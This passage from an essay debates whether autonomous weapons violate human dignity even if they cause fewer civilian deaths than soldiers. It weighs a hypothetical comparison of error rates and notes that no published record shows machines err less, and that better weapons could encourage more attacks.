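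If the objection is right, a perfect safety record would not answer it. Many people would refuse to let software pass a death sentence even if it never convicted an innocent person. Google wrote in 2019, in a document the ICRC quotes, that society will probably always want a human to make some sensitive decisions, "no matter how accurate an AI system is".

The main reply is that preventing wrongful deaths matters more than having a person make each decision. Suppose soldiers kill 20 civilians by mistake in every 1,000 attacks, and a machine would kill five. Rejecting the machine would then mean 15 more civilian deaths per 1,000 attacks, and the people who died would gain little from having a person make the decision. CNA suggests that if autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes, using them might count as one of the precautions that the law of war requires.

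Defenders of autonomous weapons can add that people often kill without considering their victims as individuals. An artillery crew may fire at a map reference and never see who is there. Schwarz's argument strengthens this point, because someone who quickly approves a target from a computer's list may exercise very little moral judgement. If so, a person's approval would not restore the victim's dignity, and the dignity objection would apply to token human review as well as to autonomous weapons.

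No experiment can show whether the manner of a death matters apart from the number of deaths. But the practical disagreement is narrower than the moral one, because the objection to the manner of death is weak against a system that shoots down missiles and strongest against weapons that target people. For weapons that target people, the reply to the objection depends on proof that they make mistakes less often than humans, and nobody has published a record that establishes this.

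A lower rate would also not guarantee fewer deaths. Cummings acknowledges that better weapons could make governments less inclined to try diplomacy. If the machine in the example led an army to make 5,000 attacks instead of 1,000, it would kill 25 civilians by mistake, compared with the 20 that soldiers would have killed.
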